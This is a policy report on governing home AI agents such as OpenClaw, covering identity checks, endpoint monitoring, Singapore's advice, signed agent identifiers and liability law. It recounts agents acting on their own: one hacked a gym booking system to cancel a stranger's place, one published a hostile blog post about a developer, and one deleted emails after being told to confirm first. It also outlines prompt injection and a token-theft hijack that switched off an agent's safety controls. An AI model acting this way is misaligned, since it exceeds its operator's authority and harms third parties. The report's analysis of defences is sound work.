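OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages give no price or failure rate for their checks. The inputs here are assumptions, chosen to show how the costs and errors add up:

- Each attempt at an automated check of an ID and selfie costs $2.
- Five per cent of customers fail at first, and four-fifths of them pass on a second attempt.
- Staff spend 15 minutes on each remaining case, at $40 an hour, and approve half of them.

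The first attempts for one million accounts cost $2 million, and the second attempts cost $100,000. Staff then review 10,000 cases, which takes 2,500 hours and costs another $100,000. The total is $2.2 million, or $2.20 an account. That is about what one or two days of moderate Claude Sonnet use costs, so cost alone would not rule the policy out. About 5,000 people, nearly all of them honest, would still fail.

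Suppose that 100 of the accounts carry harmful traffic, as in the earlier detection example. The provider might learn the following about them:

| How the harmful operator got access | Accounts | Name the provider has |
|---|---|---|
| With their own ID | 50 | The operator's |
| By paying someone else to pass the check | 20 | The other person's |
| With an honest customer's stolen key | 30 | The victim's |

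For each harmful operator it correctly identified, the provider would spend $44,000 and turn away about 100 honest customers. If 90 of the 100 harmful operators had used their own ID, those figures would fall to about $24,000 and 56. The calculation leaves out operators who would give up when asked for a passport, and deterring them could be the largest benefit.

It also leaves out everyone who uses the API through an intermediary. OpenRouter serves more than five million developers, according to a report by the investment firm a16z cited by Huxiu. If one of the million accounts belongs to OpenRouter, the provider has verified OpenRouter but none of those developers. A rule that covered only account holders could therefore miss more people than it identified.

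Checking only suspicious accounts would cost much less. The detector in the earlier example flagged about 5,100 accounts, including 99 of the 100 harmful ones. With the same prices and failure rates, checking every flagged account would cost about $11,000 and turn away about 25 honest customers. The provider would still correctly identify about 50 harmful operators, and it could warn the owners of the stolen keys. A real detector would probably miss far more harmful accounts, though, and the check would come only after the agent had done something suspicious.

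### Arguments over a legal duty

Each API provider currently decides which customers to check. A provider that asks for a passport may lose customers to one that doesn't, and those who leave could include the people it most wanted to identify. A legal duty to check customers would remove much of the advantage of skipping checks by setting the same minimum for every provider in the country. Foreign companies could still offer anonymous access unless the law also applied to services they sold there.

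A universal duty would also make it less useful to divide an agent's work among providers. If every company whose models MJ Rathbun's operator used had verified its customers, each would have had a record of the operator's name. To get it, Scott Shambaugh would still have needed to find out which companies to ask, and probably to get a court order.

The main objection is that the records could leak. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that the ID data may include an image of the document, its number and the holder's date of birth. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the data may also include templates of the user's facial geometry, which people can't change after a leak as they could a password.

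Anthropic's contractor Persona holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic can open them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. The contract allows Persona to use them only for verification and fraud prevention. Outsourcing keeps the images off the AI company's systems but gathers many people's documents in one place. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos. Requiring every provider to verify its customers would create more such collections, some at small companies with little experience protecting them.

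Identity checks carry more privacy risk when the customer runs a home agent, because the agent's requests can contain so much private material. A thief who obtained both the requests and the identity records would know whom the requests described. A provider could reduce this risk by storing the two separately and deleting ID images soon after a check, while keeping a record that the person had passed.

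Some honest people would lose access. Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and others have documents that an automated system can't handle. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a solo developer describes using a Taiwanese ID in Chinese with an account in English. The system reported a mismatch and locked, so the developer could not try again with a passport. Another forum user, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture by mistake, and verification was then no longer available to the organisation.

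These two complaints show how a small mistake can become permanent when there is no effective appeal, though they can't show how often this happens. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it can't give further details about a particular decision. This policy is tolerable while rejected customers keep their existing access. If the law made verification a condition of using any model, a person would need to review disputed cases and providers would need to accept other kinds of evidence.

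A general duty would also end most anonymous use. A journalist working under a repressive government, or someone seeking help to leave a violent partner, might reasonably refuse to connect a passport to an agent's transcripts. The change would be smaller for people who pay by card, because their bank already knows who they are and could tell investigators. But a bank record of a payment to an AI company reveals much less than an account that links their name to their conversations.

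Large firms would find the duty easiest to meet because they can negotiate lower prices for checks and spread the cost of lawyers and reviewers over more customers. Huxiu makes the same point about OpenAI's approval rule, which it thinks could protect established intermediaries such as OpenRouter from smaller competitors. The payments company Stripe announced in August that it was buying OpenRouter, reportedly for about $7.5 billion, so OpenRouter should have no trouble paying for compliance. OpenAI also competes with the businesses it approves, since a customer can buy access from either. An independent body with published criteria would judge more fairly which intermediaries are fit to operate.

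### Tying the check to the model or the amount of use

A law does not have to treat every customer alike. Companies already apply stricter checks to models and features that could do more harm. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes Daybreak Red, a programme that gives separately approved customers access to models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences can give approved customers access with adjusted safeguards. A declared purpose is more useful than usual in these fields because the provider can ask for evidence of a professional role and then compare the customer's requests with the work they described.

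A legal duty could follow the same pattern and require ID only for models or features that give significant help with serious attacks. Most home operators would then avoid the check, but it also would not have applied to Bird's agent or MJ Rathbun, since booking a gym class and writing a hostile blog post don't require specialised capabilities. That gap is acceptable if the duty is meant to prevent catastrophes, but not if it is meant to give every victim someone to hold responsible.

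A provider could also use volume to trigger a check, adapting Egan and Heim's proposal for cloud hosts to count an API customer's tokens or spending. This would identify some large resellers but not home agents, and a large customer can easily spread its requests over thousands of accounts, as happened in the copying campaigns. A provider could combine the totals for accounts that share payment details or network addresses, but it would first have to detect the connection.

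A general duty makes more sense for intermediaries, because each one can conceal many users. A law could require them to verify customers who want the most dangerous capabilities or show signs of serious abuse, and to give the provider a stable identifier for every user. The intermediary could keep the names and disclose them only through a legal process. Investigators could then find a criminal without millions of passports being sent to model companies.

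## Monitoring the computer the agent runs on

Identity checks establish who opened an account, and API traffic shows what the model read and wrote. The computer that runs the harness can provide a fuller record of the agent's commands, files and connections, whichever provider it uses. Employers already monitor work laptops this closely. A legal requirement to do the same in private homes would be hard to justify, and people could easily evade it.

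### What monitoring software can record

Endpoint monitoring software can record when the harness starts, which files it opens, which commands it runs and which addresses it contacts. An unmodified copy of OpenClaw is easy to spot because it listens for instructions on network port 18789, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Repeated connections to a model API are another sign that an agent is running.

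The log could also show a program opening the file that holds the agent's passwords and API keys. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* notes that OpenClaw stored credentials unencrypted, so any other process on the computer could read them. The operator would benefit as much as anyone from an alert when an unfamiliar program opens that file.

Many of these events mean little by themselves. Andrew Bird's agent cancelled the stranger's place by sending a request to the gym's booking system, which Bird wanted it to contact. A monitor that logged only connections would have recorded the same thing for an ordinary booking. To detect the cancellation, the monitor would have needed to read the harness's transcript or decrypt the traffic through an inspecting proxy, which usually requires someone to install the proxy's certificate on the computer.

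The rules also depend on who controls the monitoring software. An employer owns its laptops and can forbid staff to remove the software. A home user who agrees to monitoring can choose the product, read its alerts and uninstall it. A legislature could require monitoring on home computers whether or not their owners agree.

### OpenClaw on company laptops

A company's security team first has to decide whether to allow OpenClaw at all. The security firm Kaspersky warns in *Don't get pinched* that OpenClaw needs total access to the operating system and command line to work fully, and that its default settings can leak the user's data.

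A team that allows the agent can watch for known kinds of attack. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated several OpenClaw incidents. The common techniques included prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model reads), misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. Monitoring software can easily detect a changed configuration file, but an injected instruction is much harder to detect because it can arrive in an ordinary email or web page.

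Investigators reading the logs can mistake the agent's actions for the employee's, because by default the agent uses the employee's account and its commands appear under that person's name. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) recommends giving the agent its own accounts, which would let a security team distinguish its actions from the employee's.

### Counting exposed installations

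OpenClaw has a control panel that the operator opens in a browser. If the panel is reachable from the internet, a stranger may be able to use it to read credentials or run commands. Security researchers can find exposed panels by scanning internet addresses, without access to the computers themselves.

Censys published a count of OpenClaw instances exposed to the internet, and Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* gives another. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports a scan by the security firm Bitsight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* covers a fourth count, by SecurityScorecard, whose later total appears in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

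| Who counted | When, in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 instances |
| Cyera | Date not given | 24,478 servers |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 instances |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses |
| Maor Dayan | February | 42,173 instances |
| SecurityScorecard | Later in February | More than 135,000 instances |

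The often-quoted figure of about 42,000 appears to come from Dayan, a security researcher who used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. SecurityScorecard's similar figure of 40,214 comes from a separate scan. The totals are hard to compare because one address can host several instances and the scanners used different search terms.

None of these figures is a count of home agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard found the instances heavily concentrated at large cloud and hosting companies. A home router normally blocks incoming connections, so most agents on home computers would not appear in a scan.

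The sources disagree about why the panels were exposed. Censys found that OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, which would mean that operators exposed the panels themselves. Techzine, reporting SecurityScorecard's research, blames the default setting. SecurityScorecard also found 12,812 instances where an attacker could run commands remotely. A government agency could use scans like these to warn owners through their hosting companies, without installing anything on the owners' machines.

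### Flaws that let outsiders take over an agent

Keeping the control panel off the internet did not protect operators from one of the most serious early flaws, CVE-2026-25253, which scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains how an attack worked:

1. The operator clicked a malicious link, which opened OpenClaw's control panel with the address of the attacker's server in it.
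2. The panel trusted that address and connected to it, sending the operator's stored access token.
3. The attacker used the token to connect to the operator's agent, turn off its safety controls and run commands.

The operator's browser made the first connection, so even an agent that accepted only local connections was vulnerable. OpenClaw released a fix in late January, before the public disclosure on 3 February. Later that month, OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) recorded another flaw, ClawJacked, that also let malicious websites take control of local agents.

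Nvidia's NemoClaw, which IMDA describes as a more secure version of OpenClaw, had a similar problem. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) describes a network setting that let websites reach Ollama, a program for running downloaded models, and plant lasting instructions in the agent. An operator can therefore be responsible for a computer without having chosen what its agent did.

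IMDA cites more than 400 vulnerabilities recorded by late April, including over 100 rated high and over ten rated critical. These totals partly reflect how many people were looking for vulnerabilities. The OpenClaw project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. The project judged these reports itself, but many of the rejected reports it gives as examples are plainly weak, such as those objecting that the agent can run commands, which it was built to do.

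An outside audit gives a better idea of the software's later condition. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. OpenClaw fixed all those that needed action. Some of the flaws arose because permissions did not carry over correctly from one step of a task to the next. The auditors recommended rechecking permissions during long tasks, so that an operator who withdraws access can stop work already under way.

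### Singapore's advice, control by control

IMDA published its case study on 14 May 2026, drawing on the experience of government agencies and companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It contains 27 recommendations, none legally binding. The table groups them, with an assessment of what each would have done in the two cases from the start of the report.

| IMDA's advice | The gym and Rathbun cases |
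|---|---|
| Keep OpenClaw away from critical systems, payments and sensitive data. | No effect. Neither task needed them. |
| Use several agents with narrow roles. | Little effect. Rathbun already had one main job. |
| Run the agent on a separate machine, without administrator rights, and limit its files and applications. | No effect on the victims. Rathbun already ran on a virtual machine. |
| Match the agent's freedom to the risk, and require approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions. | Could have stopped both, if the operator had refused. |
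| Enforce approval in software, because an agent may ignore a written instruction. | Would have made the approval step more reliable. |
| Keep the off-switch, network rules and logs where the agent can't change them. | Could have preserved evidence from the agent, but not from an operator who deleted everything. |
| Send outgoing traffic through a proxy that enforces rules. | A list of permitted websites would have failed, because both agents acted through sites they needed. |
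| Tighten the default settings. | Depends on the setting. An approval rule would have helped most. |
| Give the agent its own accounts, hide real credentials from it and replace them regularly. | Rathbun had its own accounts, which helped conceal the operator. |
| Use only trusted skills and sources. | No known effect. Neither account mentions a malicious skill. |
| Before use, test the agent against realistic risks, forbidden actions, refused approvals and prompt injection. | Might have revealed the gym agent's behaviour, as Aikido's experiment did. |
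| Keep lasting logs, watch for unusual behaviour and avoid long unsupervised periods. | Could have shortened Rathbun's activity and settled disputed facts. |
| Install updates, and rebuild the system from a clean copy after trouble. | Could have removed any combative instructions that Rathbun added to its own personality file. |
| Train staff. | Meant for companies. |

Much of this advice protects the operator from the agent or from an attacker. MJ Rathbun's operator followed some of it well, and the separate accounts and virtual machine kept their personal data safe but did not protect Scott Shambaugh. The Shamblog notes that the agent published its blog through the same GitHub tools it used to submit code, so blocking other websites would not have stopped its attack on him.

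The deletion of Summer Yue's emails shows why IMDA wants approval enforced in software. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that her agent began deleting messages from her inbox after she had told it to "confirm before acting." That instruction was only text in the model's context. With a software gate, the harness would have blocked the deletion until she approved it.

Another recommendation is to keep passwords out of the model's context. The agent sends a request containing a placeholder, and a separate program replaces the placeholder with the real credential from a secure store. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing everything in its context then gets the placeholder instead of the credential. This setup is realistic for a company but demanding for a casual OpenClaw user.

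IMDA accepts that these limits make a personal assistant less useful. It wants operators to choose the risk deliberately instead of accepting whatever risk comes with settings they never read. The Australian agency ASD more simply advises individuals to use agents for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve the agents' actions. Booking a gym class would presumably have counted as low-risk, so only the advice on approval would have helped Bird.

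China has also issued OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers and developers, according to a notice of 23 March 2026 from its State Council Information Office, which IMDA cites. The guidance to cloud providers could affect agents on rented servers. For an agent on a home computer, its effect would depend mainly on the user and the software's developers.

### Requiring monitoring at home

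Users could evade a law requiring monitoring on home computers because they can rewrite the agent software. An operator could change OpenClaw's name and network port, or run ZeroClaw on a ten-dollar board with no monitor installed. The law would therefore have to cover almost any device that can run a small program. People planning a crime would have the strongest reason to evade monitoring, while careless hobbyists would probably leave the monitor on.

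Watching the home's internet connection would be less intrusive, but encryption would hide what the agent was doing. If the operator uses a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through another company's server, the internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN.

Most of the activity a monitor recorded would be lawful. Suppose a million homes each run an agent that takes 200 actions a day, and the monitor wrongly reports one action in 100,000. The monitor would produce 2,000 false reports a day, each about somebody's private computer.

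Disputes over scanning phones for child abuse images give some idea of how the public would react. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with digital fingerprints of known illegal images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple staff would have reviewed an account only after about 30 matches. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could demand searches for other material. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

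The European Commission proposed a law in May 2022 that could have required messaging services to look for images of child sexual abuse. For encrypted services, that would in practice have meant scanning on users' devices. EU governments had agreed on a negotiating position without compulsory scanning by November 2025.

Those plans had two advantages that a law on home agents would lack. The images were already illegal, and software could compare each photo with a fixed list. No similar list exists for an agent's actions, which may be harmful only because nobody authorised them. Apple also controlled the phone's operating system and the photo service, while no single company controls an open-source harness.

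American law would be another obstacle. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police had conducted a search when they pointed a heat sensor at a house to look for lamps used to grow marijuana. Software that reads files inside the home is far more intrusive than a heat sensor.

Lu's distinction between a cloud customer's usage figures and encrypted content also favours home users, because files on a home computer may never have gone to any business. Lu adds that a company may count as an agent of the government if it has no purpose of its own for the monitoring. A security firm required by law to report its customers' AI agents could be in that position. A clause in its terms of service might not count as consent unless it was specific and clear.

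After an incident, investigators can ask a court for a warrant to search a particular computer. This avoids monitoring everyone else, but it works only if investigators can identify the operator and the evidence is still intact.

### Safer defaults in the harness

Default settings can help people who would never read a 27-point list. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, stops any installation that would expose the agent to a network without authentication. According to TechSpot, it can also limit the agent to one working folder, and a one-time approval expires if an automated task changes its behaviour. Sandboxing is still off by default.

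A regulator could require harness distributors to turn sandboxing on by default and let operators turn it off. This would have protected many users' files, but it would not have prevented the harm in the gym and Rathbun cases, because that harm happened on other people's websites.

Requiring approval before an agent publishes something or alters another person's records would have mattered more. Bird would have had to decide whether the agent should cancel the stranger's place. Rathbun's operator, who often told the agent not to ask, might have approved the attack without reading it or turned off the requirement, but either would have been a deliberate choice.

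It is hard to decide which actions need approval. A harness that requires approval for everything becomes tiresome, and one that requires it only for deleting files would let the agent publish a hostile blog post. OpenClaw can now use OpenAI's coding harness, Codex, which includes a feature called Guardian that checks individual actions. Such a check could let routine actions through and hold back unusual ones, but it would sometimes misjudge them.

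Open-source developers may reasonably object to a legal duty, since volunteers write much of the code and anyone can publish an altered version. It would make more sense to place the duty on an organisation that distributes a harness to the public than on each contributor. This would not stop operators who deliberately install an unsafe copy, but many careless hobbyists would probably keep the defaults.

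### Permission prompts in the operating system

Phones already prompt the owner for permission before an app uses the camera or reads contacts. A computer could show a similar prompt when a harness first tries to open a mailbox or password store. The prompt would come from outside the harness, so the agent could not remove it by rewriting its own settings.

An operating-system prompt that asks the user to grant access doesn't control what the agent does once it has that access. Chris Boyd deliberately gave OpenClaw access to his messages, so he would presumably have approved the request. Bird would have allowed his agent to contact the gym, and Rathbun's virtual machine contained little that its operator wanted to protect. Such prompts would probably not have changed any of these cases.

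Frequent prompts also encourage people to approve everything or save their answers. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding harness saves approved commands, including any passwords or keys in them. The security firm Apiiro found 2,539 exposed credentials across 1,994 public GitHub repositories.

### Keeping logs for a later inquiry

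A local log can't prevent the first harm, but it can show who caused it. In the gym case, a complete log would have settled the disputed order of events. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an ABC passage in which Bird's question comes before the agent's report of the cancellation, but the passage doesn't give the time of the cancellation itself.

According to The Shamblog, Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond the agent's actions on GitHub. The harness's transcript could have shown whether the operator ordered the attack and when the agent's personality file changed, but the operator deleted the machines that would have held the transcript.

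OpenClaw 2.0 stores its conversations in a local database, which should survive a restart. Its optional incognito mode keeps a conversation only in memory, although some audit records remain, without the conversation's content. A rule could require harnesses to keep a basic record by default, including the time of each action, the tool used and whether a person approved it. This record would usually be enough to investigate a cancelled booking without storing every email the agent read.

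The operator could still delete or alter the log. A copy held by an outside company would be safer from tampering but could leak. A more limited rule could keep the log at home and penalise operators who destroy it after learning of a complaint. Bird would have had a reason to comply, but Rathbun's operator could have ignored the rule as long as they stayed anonymous.

### Duties on distributors of add-ons

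A public marketplace is easier to regulate than thousands of home computers. ClawHub had hundreds of malicious skills in February, and Cyera separately counted 179 skills that downloaded unsigned, password-protected programs from GitHub. The law could require a marketplace to scan add-ons, identify their publishers, quickly remove dangerous add-ons and warn people who installed them. OpenClaw 2.0 already shows users where a plugin came from before they install it.

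Automated scanning makes mistakes here too. OpenClaw reported that its team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month, including around 460 appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. A legal duty would therefore need a quick appeals process, or small developers could lose users over a false alarm. The duty would reduce the theft of passwords and API keys, but it would not have stopped Bird's or Rathbun's agent from misusing the ordinary tools it already had.

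## Tracing an agent's actions to a responsible person

The victim of an agent usually sees only an account name or an internet address. Scott Shambaugh could read everything the agent MJ Rathbun had published about him and still not know whom to ask to take it down. In The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, he warned that hiring, journalism and the courts all assume that actions can be traced to real people.

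GitHub's terms allow an automated account only if a human sets it up, gives a valid email address and accepts responsibility for what it does. Somebody was therefore responsible for MJ Rathbun from the start, but the victim can't identify that person from the rule.

### What a website can see

A website's operator learns about a visitor from the visitor's internet address, any account the visitor logs into, and headers, which are short lines of text sent with each request. The User-Agent header names the program making the request. The program's author chooses that text, and anyone who runs the program can change it.

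| How the agent contacts the website | What the website receives | Does it reveal an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| A command-line tool such as curl | A User-Agent that names the tool | It reveals automation, but an ordinary script looks the same. |
| The harness's page-fetching tool | Whatever User-Agent the harness's settings specify | Only if the text names the harness |
| A browser that the harness starts | Normal browser headers, often from a home connection | Sometimes. Automated browsers can set a flag that the page can read, but operators can hide it. |
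| The operator's own logged-in browser | The operator's usual account, cookies and address | Rarely. Speed and regular timing are the main clues. |
| Any tool that signs its requests | A signature, and the address of a list of public keys | Yes, and the website can check it. |

An internet address leads to an internet provider or a hosting company, which normally gives out the customer's name only under a legal order. An account can lead to a person faster. Andrew Bird was a member of the gym, so the gym could presumably have found him in its own records. The stranger who lost a place on the waitlist could not have found him, and didn't know there was anyone to look for.

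### How an agent identifier works

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that each running instance of an AI system should have its own identifier, much as each aircraft has a registration number. Anyone dealing with an agent could then look up its safety certificates or find out whom to contact to shut it down. They thought identifiers would be most worthwhile for agents that make payments or contact people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and others, also discussed "identity binding", which ties an agent to a legally responsible person or company.

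No single scheme does all of this for home agents yet. A complete one could work as follows:

1. The operator applies to an issuer, such as a model provider, a bank or an identity company. The issuer checks who the operator is.
2. The harness creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The issuer publishes the public key in an online directory with a code for the operator, a contact for complaints, an expiry date and perhaps limits on what the agent may do. The operator's name stays in the issuer's files.
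3. The harness signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the website's domain and the time, so a thief who copies it can't use it on another site or much later.
4. The website looks up the public key, checks the signature and decides what to allow.
5. If the agent causes harm, the victim or the website sends the operator's code and the evidence to the issuer. The issuer can forward the complaint, suspend the credential or, under a court order, disclose the name.
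6. To revoke the credential, the issuer removes the public key from the directory. A website that has stored a copy of the key may keep accepting signatures until it updates.

Companies already sign agents' web requests and check the signatures. Web Bot Auth, which an Internet Engineering Task Force working group took up in 2025, applies an existing standard for signed web requests to bots and agents. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can check these signatures, and OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent.

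A valid signature from ChatGPT's agent shows that the request came from OpenAI's service, and OpenAI knows which customer was using it. No such company runs a home agent. Its operator can create a key and publish it on a private website, but unless an issuer checks who the operator is, the signature proves only that the same key signed each request. MJ Rathbun could have signed every request with such a key without revealing anything about its operator.

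A signature also doesn't show that the operator wanted the action. Someone who hijacks an agent through a malicious email can make it send correctly signed requests. If the private key is stored in a file the agent can read, as OpenClaw's API keys are, a thief could copy the key and impersonate the agent until the issuer revokes the credential.

### Official standards and registries

In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, which concentrated on agents that organisations use in their own systems. A company can issue and revoke each agent's identity through its staff login system, but that doesn't help a gym that receives a request from an agent on an unknown home computer.

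Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want NIST to go further. Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 9 September, NIST would write standards for finding agents on a network, verifying who built and operates them, and revoking their access, according to Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The bill calls for verifiable proof of identity, so a vendor's assurance would not be enough. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

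Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would start with the companies that supply agents. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could set up a registry of agent software providers, which people could use to establish human ownership of their agents. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the draft covered agents that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform. The gym would probably not count as a large online platform, and an operator who runs a modified copy of OpenClaw might not have a provider for the FTC to vet.

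Few agents seem to identify themselves now. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. ChatGPT's agent stood out because it signed its requests. The index covers well-known products, whose makers have a reputation to protect. Nobody has published a comparable count for home agents, and the scans for exposed OpenClaw control panels didn't cover what the agents sent to websites.

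### "Know your agent" in payments

Payment companies have a stronger reason to identify agents, because somebody has to bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. "Know your agent" schemes extend know-your-customer checks to the software. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) writes that market participants need to know who authorised an agent's action, what limits applied, whether the seller delivered, and how to reconstruct the transaction.

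Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets a merchant recognise an approved shopping agent by its signed requests. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, uses a "mandate", a signed record of what the buyer authorised, such as one pair of running shoes for less than $100. If the agent orders two pairs, the merchant can see that the order exceeds the mandate.

Operators can avoid these schemes by paying in cryptocurrency. As Gong explains, a bank won't deal with a software agent until it has checked the customer and decided who is liable, whereas a blockchain wallet can hold and send money without either step. Developers are building public registries that record a blockchain agent's identity and reputation. A registry can show that an agent has behaved well under the same key for a year, but it doesn't necessarily reveal who owns the key.

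Neither agent in the two main cases had to make a payment to cause harm. A mandate to book classes for Andrew Bird would have prevented the cancellation of another member's reservation only if the gym's software had compared the cancellation with the mandate. Software that could make that comparison could more easily check whether the reservation belonged to Bird.

### Will only honest operators use identifiers?

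People who want to stay anonymous, whether criminals or experimenters, have no reason to attach a traceable credential to an agent. Supporters of identifiers reply that websites can refuse or limit agents that don't carry one. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues suggested that companies supplying tools and computing power could put similar pressure on people who run their own agents by making access conditional on identification.

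However, a website has to tell unsigned agents from people before it can block only the agents. Suppose a site receives 100,000 visits a day, of which 1,000 come from agents, and 100 of those are signed. If the site blocked every unsigned visit, it would stop 900 visits from agents and 99,000 from people.

The policy works better when applied to particular actions than to whole websites. A site could let anyone read its pages but require either an agent identifier or proof of a human before a visitor opens an account, posts in public or sends messages in bulk. Honest operators would also benefit, because a trusted credential might let their agents avoid the CAPTCHAs that now stop home agents. A criminal could still pay a person to complete the human check, but would have to do so for every account.

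Limits on unsigned agents reduce harm only when the harm requires many actions. If GitHub had restricted MJ Rathbun to one code contribution a day, the agent would have bothered fewer maintainers, but it needed only one rejection and one blog post to attack Shambaugh.

Identifiers also reduce honest operators' privacy. Websites could use a permanent code to follow an agent, and therefore its operator, across the internet. An issuer can prevent this by creating a different code for each website. Preventing issuers from becoming gatekeepers is harder. If most websites accepted credentials from only three companies, someone rejected by all three could hardly use a home agent.

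### What websites can do without identifiers

The gym's software needed a simple authorisation check. When a member asks to cancel a reservation, the server should refuse unless the logged-in member made the reservation or is an authorised employee. The software already made this check for new reservations.

The flaw is common. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, calls it "broken object level authorization" and ranked it first in its 2023 list of security risks for APIs. A person could have exploited the gym's version by hand, but few members would have examined the booking system to get into a class. Bird's agent did so without being asked. Schneier expects AI to find and exploit any vulnerabilities that exist, and concludes that defences have to improve very quickly.

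Websites can also make harmful actions easier to reverse. The gym could keep a cancelled reservation for an hour and email the member a link to restore it. Chan and colleagues proposed "rollbacks" of this kind in 2025. Bird told his agent to undo the cancellation within the same conversation, so even a short period would probably have been enough. The email would also have told the stranger about the cancellation.

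These measures work against both people and agents, whatever model or harness the operator uses. They are less effective against hostile writing, because a host can suspend an account and remove a post after a complaint but can't check before publication whether every critical blog post is fair.

### When nobody ordered the hack

If a website's defences fail, the victim may turn to the law. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. One provision punishes reckless damage, but the wording quoted in *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) still requires the access to be intentional. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

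An operator who orders an agent to break into a company clearly meets that standard. The law is poorly suited to cases where the operator asks for something harmless and the agent breaks in without being told to. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a CFAA charge in such a case under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, disagreed, arguing that after several public incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know what its agents could do.

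Kajunju's argument is much stronger against an AI company that has investigated its own agents than against a home operator. A home operator may have read that agents sometimes hack websites but not expect it to happen during a gym booking. If the operator had read about Aikido's experiment and then used the same agent on similar software without supervision, it would be easier to argue that they were reckless. A prosecutor would still have to show intentional access.

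Earlier cases help only a little because they involved deliberate acts by the defendants. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who had designed a self-copying program to enter other people's computers. It spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021 a court allowed a claim against Porsche, which had chosen to send a remote software update that accidentally damaged a car's system. Cohen and colleagues consider both cases useful guidance but note that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

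Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only if someone violated it, and they must usually show at least $5,000 in losses within a year or a more serious harm such as physical injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) contrasts Weil's warning with the Trump administration's view that existing liability law protects the public better than new rules would.

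### Negligence and defective products

Negligence doesn't require intent. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused a foreseeable loss that the law compensates. An operator who gives an agent access to other people's records and never checks its work could be negligent. So could a gym software company that doesn't check who owns a reservation.

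An employer is generally liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The same rule doesn't automatically apply to AI agents, because the law treats software as a tool. The victim normally has to show fault by a person or company that made or used the agent.

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, including individual users, from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, and an operator can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) is wrong to date the law to January 2027 and to describe it as assigning liability to the firm that deploys the agent.

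Product liability law targets manufacturers. A 2025 American bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let victims and attorneys general sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not a lost gym class or a damaged reputation.

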